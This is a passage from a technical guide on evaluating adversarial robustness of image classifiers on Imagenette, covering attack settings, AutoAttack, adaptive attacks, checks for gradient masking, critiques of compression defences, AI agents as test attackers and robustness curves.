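These models produce 1,000 scores, one per class, and the evaluator has to ignore 990 of them. In the usual ImageNet order, which the data library Meerkat also uses for Imagenette, the remaining ten are

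S = {0, 217, 482, 491, 497, 566, 569, 571, 574, 701},

from tench (0) to parachute (701). If z_k(x) is the model's raw score for class k, the masked classifier's answer is the k in S with the largest z_k(x). *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) describes discarding the other scores before converting them to probabilities, while *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes picking the most probable class within the subset. Both give the same answer, because the conversion keeps the scores in the same order.

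The attack has to target the masked classifier. An attack on the full model may stop once the prediction changes from "church" to "monastery", which is one of the 990 ignored classes. The masked classifier may still predict "church", and the evaluator would count the image as robust without having tried to push it towards the other nine classes.

Subsets that merge several ImageNet classes into one also need a rule for scoring each merged class. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), which uses Restricted ImageNet, averages the scores within each merged class for the rival models but uses only the first class's score for its own model. The comparison can therefore be affected by the scoring rules as well as the models. Imagenette avoids this problem because each of its classes is a single ImageNet class.

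Masking makes the task easier without changing the network. In *SpecDrop* (2026), restricting an ImageNet classifier to the classes in each image's broad category raised its clean accuracy from 73.36% to 81.44%. Imagenette's classes are less alike than the classes within such a category, so masking out all other classes probably removes even more errors. A masked score is therefore not comparable with the same model's RobustBench score.

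The ImageNet model is also not a fair comparison for a defence trained only on Imagenette, because it was trained on 1.28 million images, about 135 times as many, and may differ in architecture and training budget. It is best used as a reference point. A defence that comes close to it with 9,469 training images has done well, but one that falls short may only have lacked data. If the defence starts from ImageNet weights, its adversarially trained baseline should start from the same weights.

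### Test images that the model has already seen

ImageNet-trained models have a further advantage on Imagenette, because most of its validation images were in their training set. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, or 500 for Imagenette's ten classes, but Imagenette's current validation set has 3,925. The labels of ImageNet's test set are not public, so at least 3,425 of these images, or 87%, must come from ImageNet's training set.

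The dataset's history suggests an even higher share. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists the sizes of both versions:

| Version | Training images | Validation images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,894 | 500 | 13,394 |
| Since December 2019 | 9,469 | 3,925 | 13,394 |

The original validation set is exactly as large as ImageNet's for ten classes, and the total number of images did not change. The original version therefore probably kept ImageNet's own division, and the 70/30 split, which TensorFlow dates to 6 December 2019, probably mixed the two parts and divided them again. If the new division was random, only about 147 of the 3,925 validation images come from ImageNet's validation set, and the other 96% come from its training set. Evaluators can get an exact count if the downloaded files keep their ImageNet names, which begin with "ILSVRC2012_val"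 for validation images and with a class code such as "n01440764" for training images.

An ImageNet-trained classifier has therefore already learned the correct labels of most test images. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights scored 99.8% on Imagenette's validation set and about 80% on ImageNet images. The best networks on Imagenette's leaderboards for ordinary accuracy, which require training from random weights, reach about 95%. The overlap probably explains part of these gaps, but the easier task and the larger training set also contribute, and we can't tell from these scores how much each factor matters.

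The effect on robust accuracy could be larger. Yang and colleagues got a near-perfect score by training on CIFAR-10's test images, but this was an extreme case because the network had only 10,000 images to learn. A robust ImageNet model fits its 1.28 million training images much less closely, so the pretrained model's advantage should be smaller, but it still has one. Large networks may also memorise more than small ones, so the overlap could distort a comparison between two pretrained models of different sizes.

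There are several remedies:

- **Train from random weights on Imagenette.** The tests in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* use no pretraining, even for networks with 43 to 60 million parameters. This is the simplest remedy and should be the default for the main comparison.
- **Use the original split.** If its 500 validation images are ImageNet's own, pretrained models have not trained on them. Models trained from scratch should then use the original 12,894 training images, because the current training set probably contains about 350 of those 500. The cost is precision, with a margin of about 4 points either way instead of 1.6.
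- **Test on newer photographs.** ImageNet-V2 is a test set that researchers collected later by following ImageNet's original procedure. It has only about 100 images for these ten classes, enough to reveal a large drop but not to rank defences.
- **Pretrain on the other 990 classes.** This keeps most of the benefit of pretraining and removes the overlap, but someone has to pay for the ImageNet training.

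### What ten classes hide

Two methods can score almost equally on a ten-class task but differ clearly on a harder one. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the single-step methods FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PCO score 49.89% and 48.52% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size and number of training images, they score 26.29% and 19.97%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gap grows to more than 8 points. Pan and Yao find that rankings mostly carry over between the three datasets, but the results for these two methods and NuAT show that doing well on ten classes doesn't guarantee doing well on more.

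One reason is that Imagenette has few similar classes. It contains a single dog breed, so an attacker who wants to change a prediction of "English springer" must push the image towards something like a church or a fish. On ImageNet, a slight change towards another spaniel would be enough.

Studies that include both datasets find similar broad trends but different details. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained parts of networks on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and ImageNet, and the early layers mattered most for robustness on all three. But later layers mattered more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and the middle layers also mattered a lot on ImageNet. The number of classes may not explain the ImageNet difference, because that experiment also used a smaller budget, a faster form of adversarial training and no clean images during retraining.

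*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* tests several defences, including one that compresses each image as a JPEG several times before classifying it. On Imagenette, five rounds brought accuracy under attack at 8/255 above 90%, close to the accuracy without an attack. On ImageNet, ten rounds did not close the gap between the two accuracies at any quality setting, and at one setting accuracy under attack was still rising after 50 rounds. These results may overstate the defence's robustness on both datasets, since each round could make gradients less useful to the attack. Even so, someone who chose five rounds based on the Imagenette results would have used too few on ImageNet.

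Evaluators who lack the compute for full ImageNet can still check for this. A defence that works with an existing classifier needs no new training, so they can test it on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. For a training method, they can repeat the main comparison on Imagewoof, a companion dataset of ten ImageNet dog breeds. These classes are much more alike than Imagenette's ten, and the best networks trained from scratch reach about 90% clean accuracy, compared with 95% on Imagenette. If the defence beats its baseline on Imagenette but not on Imagewoof, its advantage may depend on the classes being easy to tell apart.

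## Setting the attack and checking that it works

Even with fair budgets, baselines and test images, a ranking can be wrong if the attack works well on one model and badly on another. Imagenette has no leaderboard to check a surprising score against, so an evaluator has to detect a failing attack from the attack's results.

### Step size

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write as

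x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · g).

Here x_i is the image after i steps, α is the step size, g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and Proj brings the result back into the budget. Under ℓ∞, g is the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every pixel value up or down by α. Proj then clips each value to within ε of the original. Under ℓ2, g is the gradient divided by its length. In both cases, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

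In N steps of size α, a pixel value can move by at most Nα. It may start at one edge of the ℓ∞ budget when the best value for the attack is at the other edge, 2ε away, so Nα should be at least 2ε. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* used ten steps of ε/4, which can move a pixel value by up to 2.5ε. At a budget of 8/255, the step is 2/255. The next table shows the effect of keeping this step fixed across a sweep of budgets.

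| Budget ε | Reach of ten steps of ε/4 | Reach of ten steps of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2.5ε | 20ε |
| 4/255 | 2.5ε | 5ε |
| 8/255 | 2.5ε | 2.5ε |
| 16/255 | 2.5ε | 1.25ε |
| 32/255 | 2.5ε | 0.6ε |

At a budget of 1/255, the fixed step of 2/255 is twice the budget, so one step, after clipping, puts a pixel value at the edge of its allowed range wherever it started. The attack can then only flip values between +1/255 and −1/255 from the original, thousands at a time, and one step may undo the progress of the last. At 32/255, ten steps cover only 20/255, so a value that starts at the original can't reach the edge. These faults can make a model look more robust than it is at both ends of the robustness curve.

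### Steps, restarts and the loss

An attack has converged when more steps no longer break more images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest checking this by doubling the number of steps. They report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, gradient attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but that some cases have needed a million. They see little reason to stop early, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

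On Imagenette, the evaluator could attack the 500 pilot images with 10, 20, 40 and more steps, and stop when two doublings in a row each break at most one more image. The step size α should shrink as the number of steps N grows, because with a fixed step size of ε/4, a pixel value may keep jumping back and forth around its best value and stay up to ε/8 away from it, however long the attack runs. Setting α = 2.5ε/N shrinks the steps while keeping the total distance a pixel value can move at 2.5ε. The evaluator has to run this test on every model and at both ends of the sweep, since an attack may need far more steps against a defence than against its baseline.

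Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, and an image counts as broken if any run breaks it. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying this at least once, and mention that earlier work found ten or more starting points effective. Ten runs of 100 steps take as much compute as one run of 1,000 steps, and the pilot can show which breaks more images.

The loss matters as much as the number of steps. When a network is extremely confident, cross-entropy can leave PGD without a gradient, as it did with the ballot scanners, but the difference between raw class scores still provides one. Tramèr and colleagues add that a loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always reflects a stronger attack. If a defence combines a classifier with a detector and the attacker maximises the sum of their losses, the sum can become very large because the detector is completely fooled, even though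 the classifier still gives the right answer. Even finding the exact maximum would then not produce an adversarial example.

An attack can also aim at each wrong class in turn. Carlini and colleagues report that this sometimes works better than trying to cause any error at all, even though it should never be easier. One reason is that lowering the score of the right class and raising the score of a particular wrong one lead the search in different directions. Attackers usually try only a few of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, but Imagenette has only nine, so an evaluator can try them all.

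### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack makes most of these choices automatically. It runs its four attacks in a fixed order, trying each one only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, *Less is More?*, 2025).

1. APGD-CE is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD watches the loss and halves its step whenever the loss has stopped rising for a set number of steps, so it searches widely at the start and more finely later.
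2. APGD-T is Auto-PGD aimed at the highest-scoring wrong classes, one at a time.
3. FAB-T is a minimum-norm attack. It estimates where the boundary with another class lies, moves there, and then pulls the image back towards the original to shorten the perturbation.
4. Square uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image, keeps the changes that help, and makes the squares smaller as it goes.

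Because Auto-PGD adjusts its own step, nobody has to retune it for each budget in a sweep.

APGD-T's loss puts a limit on the datasets it can handle. For true class y and target class t, the attack maximises

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − ½(z₃ + z₄)),

where z_y and z_t are the raw scores of the two classes, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Suppose the scores are 12 for the true class, 7 for the target, and 3 and 1 for two others. The loss is then −5/(12 − 2) = −0.5, and it rises above zero once the target overtakes the true class. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it at −0.5, so a network can't weaken the attack just by producing larger scores.

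The formula uses the fourth-highest score, so it needs at least four classes. The untargeted version of this loss divides by z₁ − z₃, so it needs at least three. Both versions work on Imagenette, which has ten classes, but neither works on a two-class task such as reading ballot bubbles. The plain difference between the two scores is an obvious substitute in that case.

To be admitted to RobustBench, a defence must have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Nobody enforces such rules on a new dataset, so an evaluator can run AutoAttack on a defence that rounds or randomises its input and get a number that may be a very poor measure of robustness.

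### Which parts matter

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, adding one attack at a time to find out what each contributes. Three of their models were adversarially trained, and the fourth relies on masked gradients. The table gives the share of images broken at 8/255 without random starting points, and the number of forward and backward passes per image for the first model.

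| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Masked-gradient model | Passes per image, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

For the adversarially trained models, the two versions of Auto-PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples that the full set of attacks found, using about a fifth of the computation. Random starting points changed their results by about 0.1 points or less in most cases. Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks aren't worth running on models like these.

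On the masked-gradient model, however, Square broke another 10.9% of the images. An evaluator with a new defence on a new dataset doesn't know in advance whether the defence masks gradients. A sensible compromise is to run all four attacks at the headline budget and only the two Auto-PGD attacks at the others. If Square breaks more than a handful of images that survived Auto-PGD, the gradients are probably misleading, and the scores for the whole sweep are too high.

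### The same attack in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original researchers' code. It ran 815 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

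The best-known robustness curve for each model used the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found for each image. An attack's score measures how close its curve comes to this one. The score is 100% if the attack matches the best-known result on every image, and 0% if it finds no successful perturbation within the range of sizes considered.

Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, the best version of plain PGD scored 93.2%, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the best-known single-step attack, scored 62.9%. No attack that ranked first under any norm used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so combining several still helps.

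Results sometimes differed more between libraries than between methods. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the lower score to a default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance of passes before the attack could look for smaller perturbations. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD did worse, scoring 39.1% against 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used a loss based on score differences.

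Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made an attack crash. A fault that is harder to notice is that many implementations return the image from the last step, even if an earlier step found a better one. The evaluator should save every successful perturbation as soon as the attack finds it, and report the library and its version along with the attack's name.

### When a defence needs its own attack

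Carlini and colleagues say that every paper proposing a defence should include an adaptive attack, because existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may fail on a new one even if it is not robust. How much work this takes depends on the defence. Most variants of adversarial training produce an ordinary network, which AutoAttack is already well suited to attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collection of published defences for AI agents to attack, includes only a few of the dozens of variants because an attack on one would very likely work on the others.

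A purpose-built attack is essential if the defence does any of the following when it classifies an image:

- alters the image first, for example by compressing or denoising it
- makes random choices
- rejects inputs that look suspicious
- contains a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding
- runs its own optimisation for each input

It is also essential if an ordinary network fails one of the checks described below.

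An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, can easily miss that defence's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen, at least in part, using well-known techniques. One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed.

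The attack has to include the whole defence, even preprocessing steps whose gradients are awkward to work with. If a step f has no useful gradient, the attacker can still run the image through f but compute gradients using a smooth function g that gives nearly the same output. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a denoiser, whose output looks much like its input, setting g(x) = x often works.

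Randomness calls for averaging. If the defence draws a random value r each time it classifies an image, a single gradient reflects only that draw. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for n draws and follows the mean,

(1/n) · Σ ∇f_{r_i}(x),

which makes each step n times as expensive. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing r to a single value. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is probably faulty, and there is no point in studying the effect of the randomness yet.

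An attack on a detector has to produce an image that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. Tramèr and colleagues often did this by choosing a clean photograph of another class and changing the attacked image until the network's internal features matched those of the photograph. A detector that uses those features is then unlikely to reject the image. On Imagenette, the attacker could change a photograph of a church until its features matched those of a golf ball photograph.

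The attacks that Tramèr et al. used in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) were all simpler than the ones in the papers that proposed the defences. They started with plain gradient ascent on a suitable loss and added something only when that failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack doesn't work. In complicated defences, they often found that only one or two components mattered, and attacked those.

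A defence that combines a new idea with adversarial training should also be compared with adversarial training alone, because many such combinations turned out to be less robust. If the new component weakens the attack that generates the training examples, the network never learns to resist strong attacks.

### Checks on the results

Carlini and colleagues propose several checks that don't require knowing the model's true robustness. Each compares two attacks or two budgets, one of which gives the attacker all the capabilities of the other and more.

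| What should happen | Why | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy never rises with the budget | a larger budget still includes every smaller perturbation | steps that are too large, or gradients that vanish |
| Accuracy falls to zero, or at least to chance, at a very large budget | the attacker could replace the whole picture | an attack that gets stuck on some images |
| Many steps beat a single step | the first of many steps could do the same as the single one | a badly chosen step size, or misleading gradients |
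| Knowing the defence helps the attacker | an attacker can always ignore what they know | gradient masking |

The last row also covers attacks that don't use gradients. If Square beats PGD, the gradients PGD follows are misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image. Images that only the weaker attack breaks may have something in common that shows why the stronger one failed on them. Random noise gives an even cruder comparison. PGD needs improving if any of 10,000 random perturbations fools the model on an image that PGD couldn't break.

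A useful control is to attack the model with the defence's protective parts removed. The attack should then succeed easily. If it doesn't, its failure on the full defence is not evidence that the defence works.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences of the time didn't satisfy every item. A failed check is much more informative than a passed one, because it shows that at least one of the reported numbers is too high.

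### Compression defences on Imagenette

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* is a good case for trying these checks because it reports detailed results for many attacks and budgets. Its defences compress each image, decompress it and pass the result to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Compression is meant to remove the attacker's noise and keep what people would notice. The paper tests JPEG and two neural compressors, ELIC and HiFiC.

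It ran every attack in two ways. In one, the attacker ignores the compressor when computing gradients. In the other, the gradients pass through the compressor, with a smooth approximation replacing JPEG. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 under ten-step iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random start.

| Compressor | ResNet-50, compressor ignored | ResNet-50, gradients through compressor | Vision transformer, compressor ignored | Vision transformer, gradients through compressor |
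|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

Attacks are much more effective when the attacker knows the defence. With ELIC, the ResNet-50 scores 98% against an attacker who doesn't know that the image will be compressed and 28% against one who does. Only the 28% is relevant to the white-box threat model. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* reports both figures and acknowledges that the defences are much weaker against an attacker who knows about them, though it still says that they "offer meaningful protection".

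Even the 28% may be well above the true robust accuracy. The attack took only ten steps, and adding a random start raised the accuracy of the three defended ResNet-50s at 8/255 by about 1 to 3 points. A random start should make little difference to an attack that has converged, so these attacks probably hadn't. Running them again with 100 and then 1,000 steps would show whether they had.

The single-step attack fails a check outright. These are the undefended ResNet-50's scores under FGSM:

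| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 93.5% | 93.7% |

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the first gradient. That direction is reliable only close to the original image, so FGSM probably overshoots at larger budgets. Since this network has no defence, the problem must be the attack. An evaluator could correct the curve by carrying successes forward, so that an image broken at 4/255 also counts as broken at 12/255. No score at the larger budgets could then exceed 92.2%, but the attack would still be far too weak to be useful, since ten steps at 8/255 reduce the same network's score to 4%.

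The study's two minimum-norm attacks show a different problem. With gradients passing through JPEG, the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack reduces the ResNet-50's accuracy to 51.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 4 and to 28.1% at 7. Accuracy stays at 28.1% at budgets of 8, 16 and 32. A budget of 32 is more than ten times ImageNet's usual 3.0, so 28.1% can't be the true robust accuracy there. The attack failed to find adversarial examples for the images that the model still classifies correctly.

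CW's settings may explain this. The attack balances causing an error against keeping the perturbation small, and normally searches for the best weight between the two. Here the weight was fixed at 1 and the attack had 50 steps. If the penalty for a larger perturbation outweighs the reward for an error, the attack produces a small change that doesn't fool the classifier, and allowing a bigger budget afterwards doesn't help.

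DeepFool, the other minimum-norm attack, confirms that many of the surviving images aren't robust. At a budget of 32, it leaves the JPEG defence with only 15.5%, so it breaks at least 12.6% of the images that CW couldn't. But it does much worse than CW on the undefended ResNet-50, leaving 44.3% at budgets of both 16 and 32, where CW leaves about 5%. Taken at face value, DeepFool's scores at 32 would mean that the network is less robust with JPEG than without it.

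These stalls also affect a comparison between the compressors. Under CW, HiFiC keeps 59.6% at budgets of 16 and 32, and *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* credits it with "superior robustness" against this attack. But DeepFool lowers HiFiC to 28.1% at a budget of 32, so more than half of its apparent robustness to CW at that budget comes from the attack failing. The paper notes that CW and DeepFool have more settings to tune and gives them less weight.

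It used no attacks without gradients, and lists this as a limitation. Without them, one of the best tests for gradient masking is missing.

### Repeated JPEG compression

These tests are most important for the study's result with five rounds of JPEG compression, which was more than 90% accuracy at 8/255. The classifier scored far higher than Addepalli and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline, even though it had no adversarial training and the attacker's gradients passed through all five rounds.

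This could be because each round removes more of the attacker's noise, or because each makes the gradients less useful. To compute a gradient through five rounds, the attacker multiplies their derivatives together. PGD uses only the sign of the result, so a shrinking gradient doesn't matter unless it vanishes, but errors in the gradient's direction do matter and can build up from round to round.

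The results for light compression suggest that the second explanation, gradient masking, is more likely. At JPEG quality 95, the lightest setting in the study, one round removed little of the noise. Accuracy on Imagenette at 8/255 was 15.3%, even when the attacker ignored the compression. But accuracy on ImageNet at the same quality was still rising after 50 rounds. Repeating ordinary JPEG at the same quality usually changes an image very little after the first round, because the values it rounds are already close to round numbers. This isn't proof, because the smooth approximation used in the study may behave differently.

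A few experiments on the five-round defence would go a long way towards deciding it:

- Attack the one-round defence and test the resulting images on five rounds. If the extra rounds change little, most of these images should still fool the classifier.
- Use BPDA, with five real rounds for the image and only one, or none, for the gradient.
- Increase the number of steps from 10 to 100 and 1,000.
- Run Square, which doesn't use the gradients at all.
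- Raise the budget to 128/255, where accuracy can't truly exceed about a tenth.

If accuracy dropped sharply in any of the first four, the lower figure would replace the 90%. In the last, a score well above 10% would prove that the attack is failing, but it wouldn't show how much the attack overstates accuracy at 8/255. If accuracy stayed near 90% in the first four and fell as it should in the last, repeated JPEG would be a very surprising defence, and other researchers would want to attack it.

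The history of JPEG as a defence gives reason for doubt. According to *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, researchers first proposed a single round of JPEG compression as a defence in 2016, and a year later Richard Shin and Dawn Song greatly weakened it by passing gradients through a smooth approximation of JPEG.

### AI agents as outside attackers

On an established benchmark, other researchers have a reason to attack a new defence. RobustBench invites them to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's warnings suggest that a score is too high. But if a defence is tested only on Imagenette, its inventors may be the only people who ever try to break it. AI agents could do some of this outside testing.

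*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can break adversarial defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, in the researchers' original code, and 24 tidier versions written for a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed images within the budget. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the budget is 8/255. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images falls below half its clean accuracy.

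The agents first get the defence to run, then make it differentiable, then try a single-step attack and finally extend it to many steps. In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best agent on research code got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a suitable form, made 22 differentiable, carried out a single-step attack on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Most of the failures came before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. No agent that got as far as an attack worked out how to fix masked gradients.

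Results improved quickly. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, report these shares of broken defences:

| Attacker | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues said that adaptive attacks could not be automated. A fixed program such as AutoAttack still can't produce them, but agents now can for some defences, by reading a defence's code and writing an attack to suit it.

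Someone evaluating a defence on Imagenette can copy the set-up directly. The agent gets the trained model, the code and 1,000 validation images. The evaluator then checks that each returned image is within the budget and runs it through an untouched copy of the defence. This check doesn't depend on how the agent found the images or whether its explanation is right. In the March version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so the evaluator can afford many attempts with different agents, and should count an image as broken if any attempt breaks it.

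The benchmark's own standard of success is too coarse for this purpose. A defence with 83% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy would count as broken only if its robust accuracy fell below 41.5%, but an agent that lowered it to 50% would already have changed the ranking. The evaluator should therefore report the lowest accuracy that any attempt reached.

An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence than a success, because even the best ensemble failed on 63% of the real defences. It helps to try the agent first on a defence with a known weakness. One round of JPEG would do, since a simple attack that ignores the compression leaves the ResNet-50 at 98%, while one that accounts for it leaves the model at 21%. If the agent can't get close to 21% there, its failure on a new defence doesn't count as evidence that the defence works.

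## Robustness curves and single-number summaries

A sweep gives several points on each model's robustness curve. Readers usually want a single number. There are several ways to get one from a curve, but most require a choice much like choosing a budget.

### What the curve records

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define the curve as the share of inputs that some perturbation of size at most ε can turn into an error, for every ε. Most later work plots the opposite share, robust accuracy:

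ρ(ε) = (1/N) · Σ 1[r(x) > ε].

Here N is the number of test images, r(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on image x, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation has r(x) = 0 and never counts as robust.

Suppose five images have r(x) equal to 0, 3, 6, 6 and 20, in units of 1/255. Then ρ is 80% at a budget of 0, 60% at 4/255, 20% at 8/255 and 0% at 20/255. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. The measured curve uses d(x), the distance an attack finds, instead of r(x), and lies on or above the true curve.

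Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts changes in the classifier's answer instead of errors, so every model's curve starts at zero, whatever its clean accuracy. The accuracy curve is safer for comparing defences, because a classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its answer and therefore has a perfect margin curve.

Each norm has its own curve. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve sideways, but for other classifiers it can change the shape. In one constructed example, every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a curved decision boundary. Under ℓ2, accuracy falls from 100% to zero in a single jump, while under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ it falls in steps.

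### Two ways to compute it

The first way to compute the curve is to repeat a fixed-budget attack at every budget in a grid. This gives the curve only at those budgets. Between two neighbouring budgets, we know only that the curve lies between their scores.

Evaluating a grid of budgets with a strong attack takes a lot of compute. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, it used from about 190 forward and backward passes per image for a model with no robustness to about 6,700 for one with 67.8% robust accuracy. That is roughly 100 passes for each percentage point of robust accuracy, because images that survive go through all four attacks. At this rate, a model that averages 50% robust accuracy over eight budgets would need about 40,000 passes per image. Skipping images already broken at a smaller budget saves few passes, since AutoAttack breaks most of those quickly.

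Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on the budget for each image. The evaluator attacks the image at a middle budget, then tries a smaller one if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails. With eight budgets, this takes at most four attacks per image.

Cinà and colleagues used a finer version of the search to find minimum distances with fixed-budget attacks. Under ℓ∞, they started at 1/255 and doubled or halved the budget until they had one failure and one success. They then repeatedly tested the midpoint between the largest failing budget and the smallest successful one, for ten attacks in all. If an image's true minimum distance is 10.3/255, a perfect attack fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and succeeds at 16/255. Five more attacks narrow the gap to between 10.25/255 and 10.5/255.

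The search is valid only if an attack that fails at 16/255 would also fail at 8/255. A faulty attack can fail at 16/255 but succeed at 8/255, so the pilot run should still use a plain grid.

The second way is to run several minimum-norm attacks once on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation that any of them finds. Counting the images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε, for each value of ε, gives the whole curve. The evaluator can then look up the score at any budget, such as 5.3/255, without running another attack.

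Cinà and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 with at most 2,000 passes per image. The scores below measure how close each attack's curve came to the best curve known. PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks.

| Norm | Best fixed-budget attack, with search | Score | Runtime | Best minimum-norm attack | Score | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | 626 s | PDPGD | 90.8% | 285 s |
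| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD | 92.9% | 709 s | DDN | 92.9% | 278 s |
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD for ℓ1 | 90.9% | 892 s | PDPGD | 93.2% | 280 s |

Under ℓ∞, the fixed-budget attack with a search (Auto-PGD) was clearly more accurate than the minimum-norm attack (PDPGD), but took over twice as long. Under ℓ2 the two performed equally well, and under ℓ1 the minimum-norm attack was faster and more accurate. The difference in speed seems to come from attacking images in batches. When the attacks ran on one image at a time under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD took 10.0 seconds and PDPGD took 12.4.

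An evaluator can combine results from fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. If AutoAttack breaks an Imagenette image at 8/255, the smallest adversarial perturbation for that image is at most 8/255, even if every minimum-norm attack found only larger ones. Taking the smaller of the two methods' bounds for each image gives a robustness curve at least as low as either method's.

### Rankings that change with the budget

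Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single attack budget, five at a few, and five over a wide range.

They then tested five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy. AT stands for adversarial training, and KW is a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter with provable guarantees. The two versions of maximum margin regularisation (MMR) push the decision boundary away from the training images.

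| ℓ∞ budget | Undefended | AT | KW | MMR with AT | MMR for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are ordinary choices for CIFAR-10, so testing at only one of them could have produced any of these rankings.

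Risse and colleagues also prove that the more robust of two classifiers can change any number of times as the budget grows. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, they construct data and two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other.

The construction places inputs along a line, with the boundaries of classifiers A and B far apart. An attack can make each classifier misclassify only the inputs near its own boundary. Suppose two inputs lie 1.5 from A's boundary and two more lie 3.5 from it, while one input lies 0.5 from B's boundary and two more lie 2.5 from it. Without an attack, both classifiers are right on all seven inputs.

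| Budget | Errors by A | Errors by B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B |

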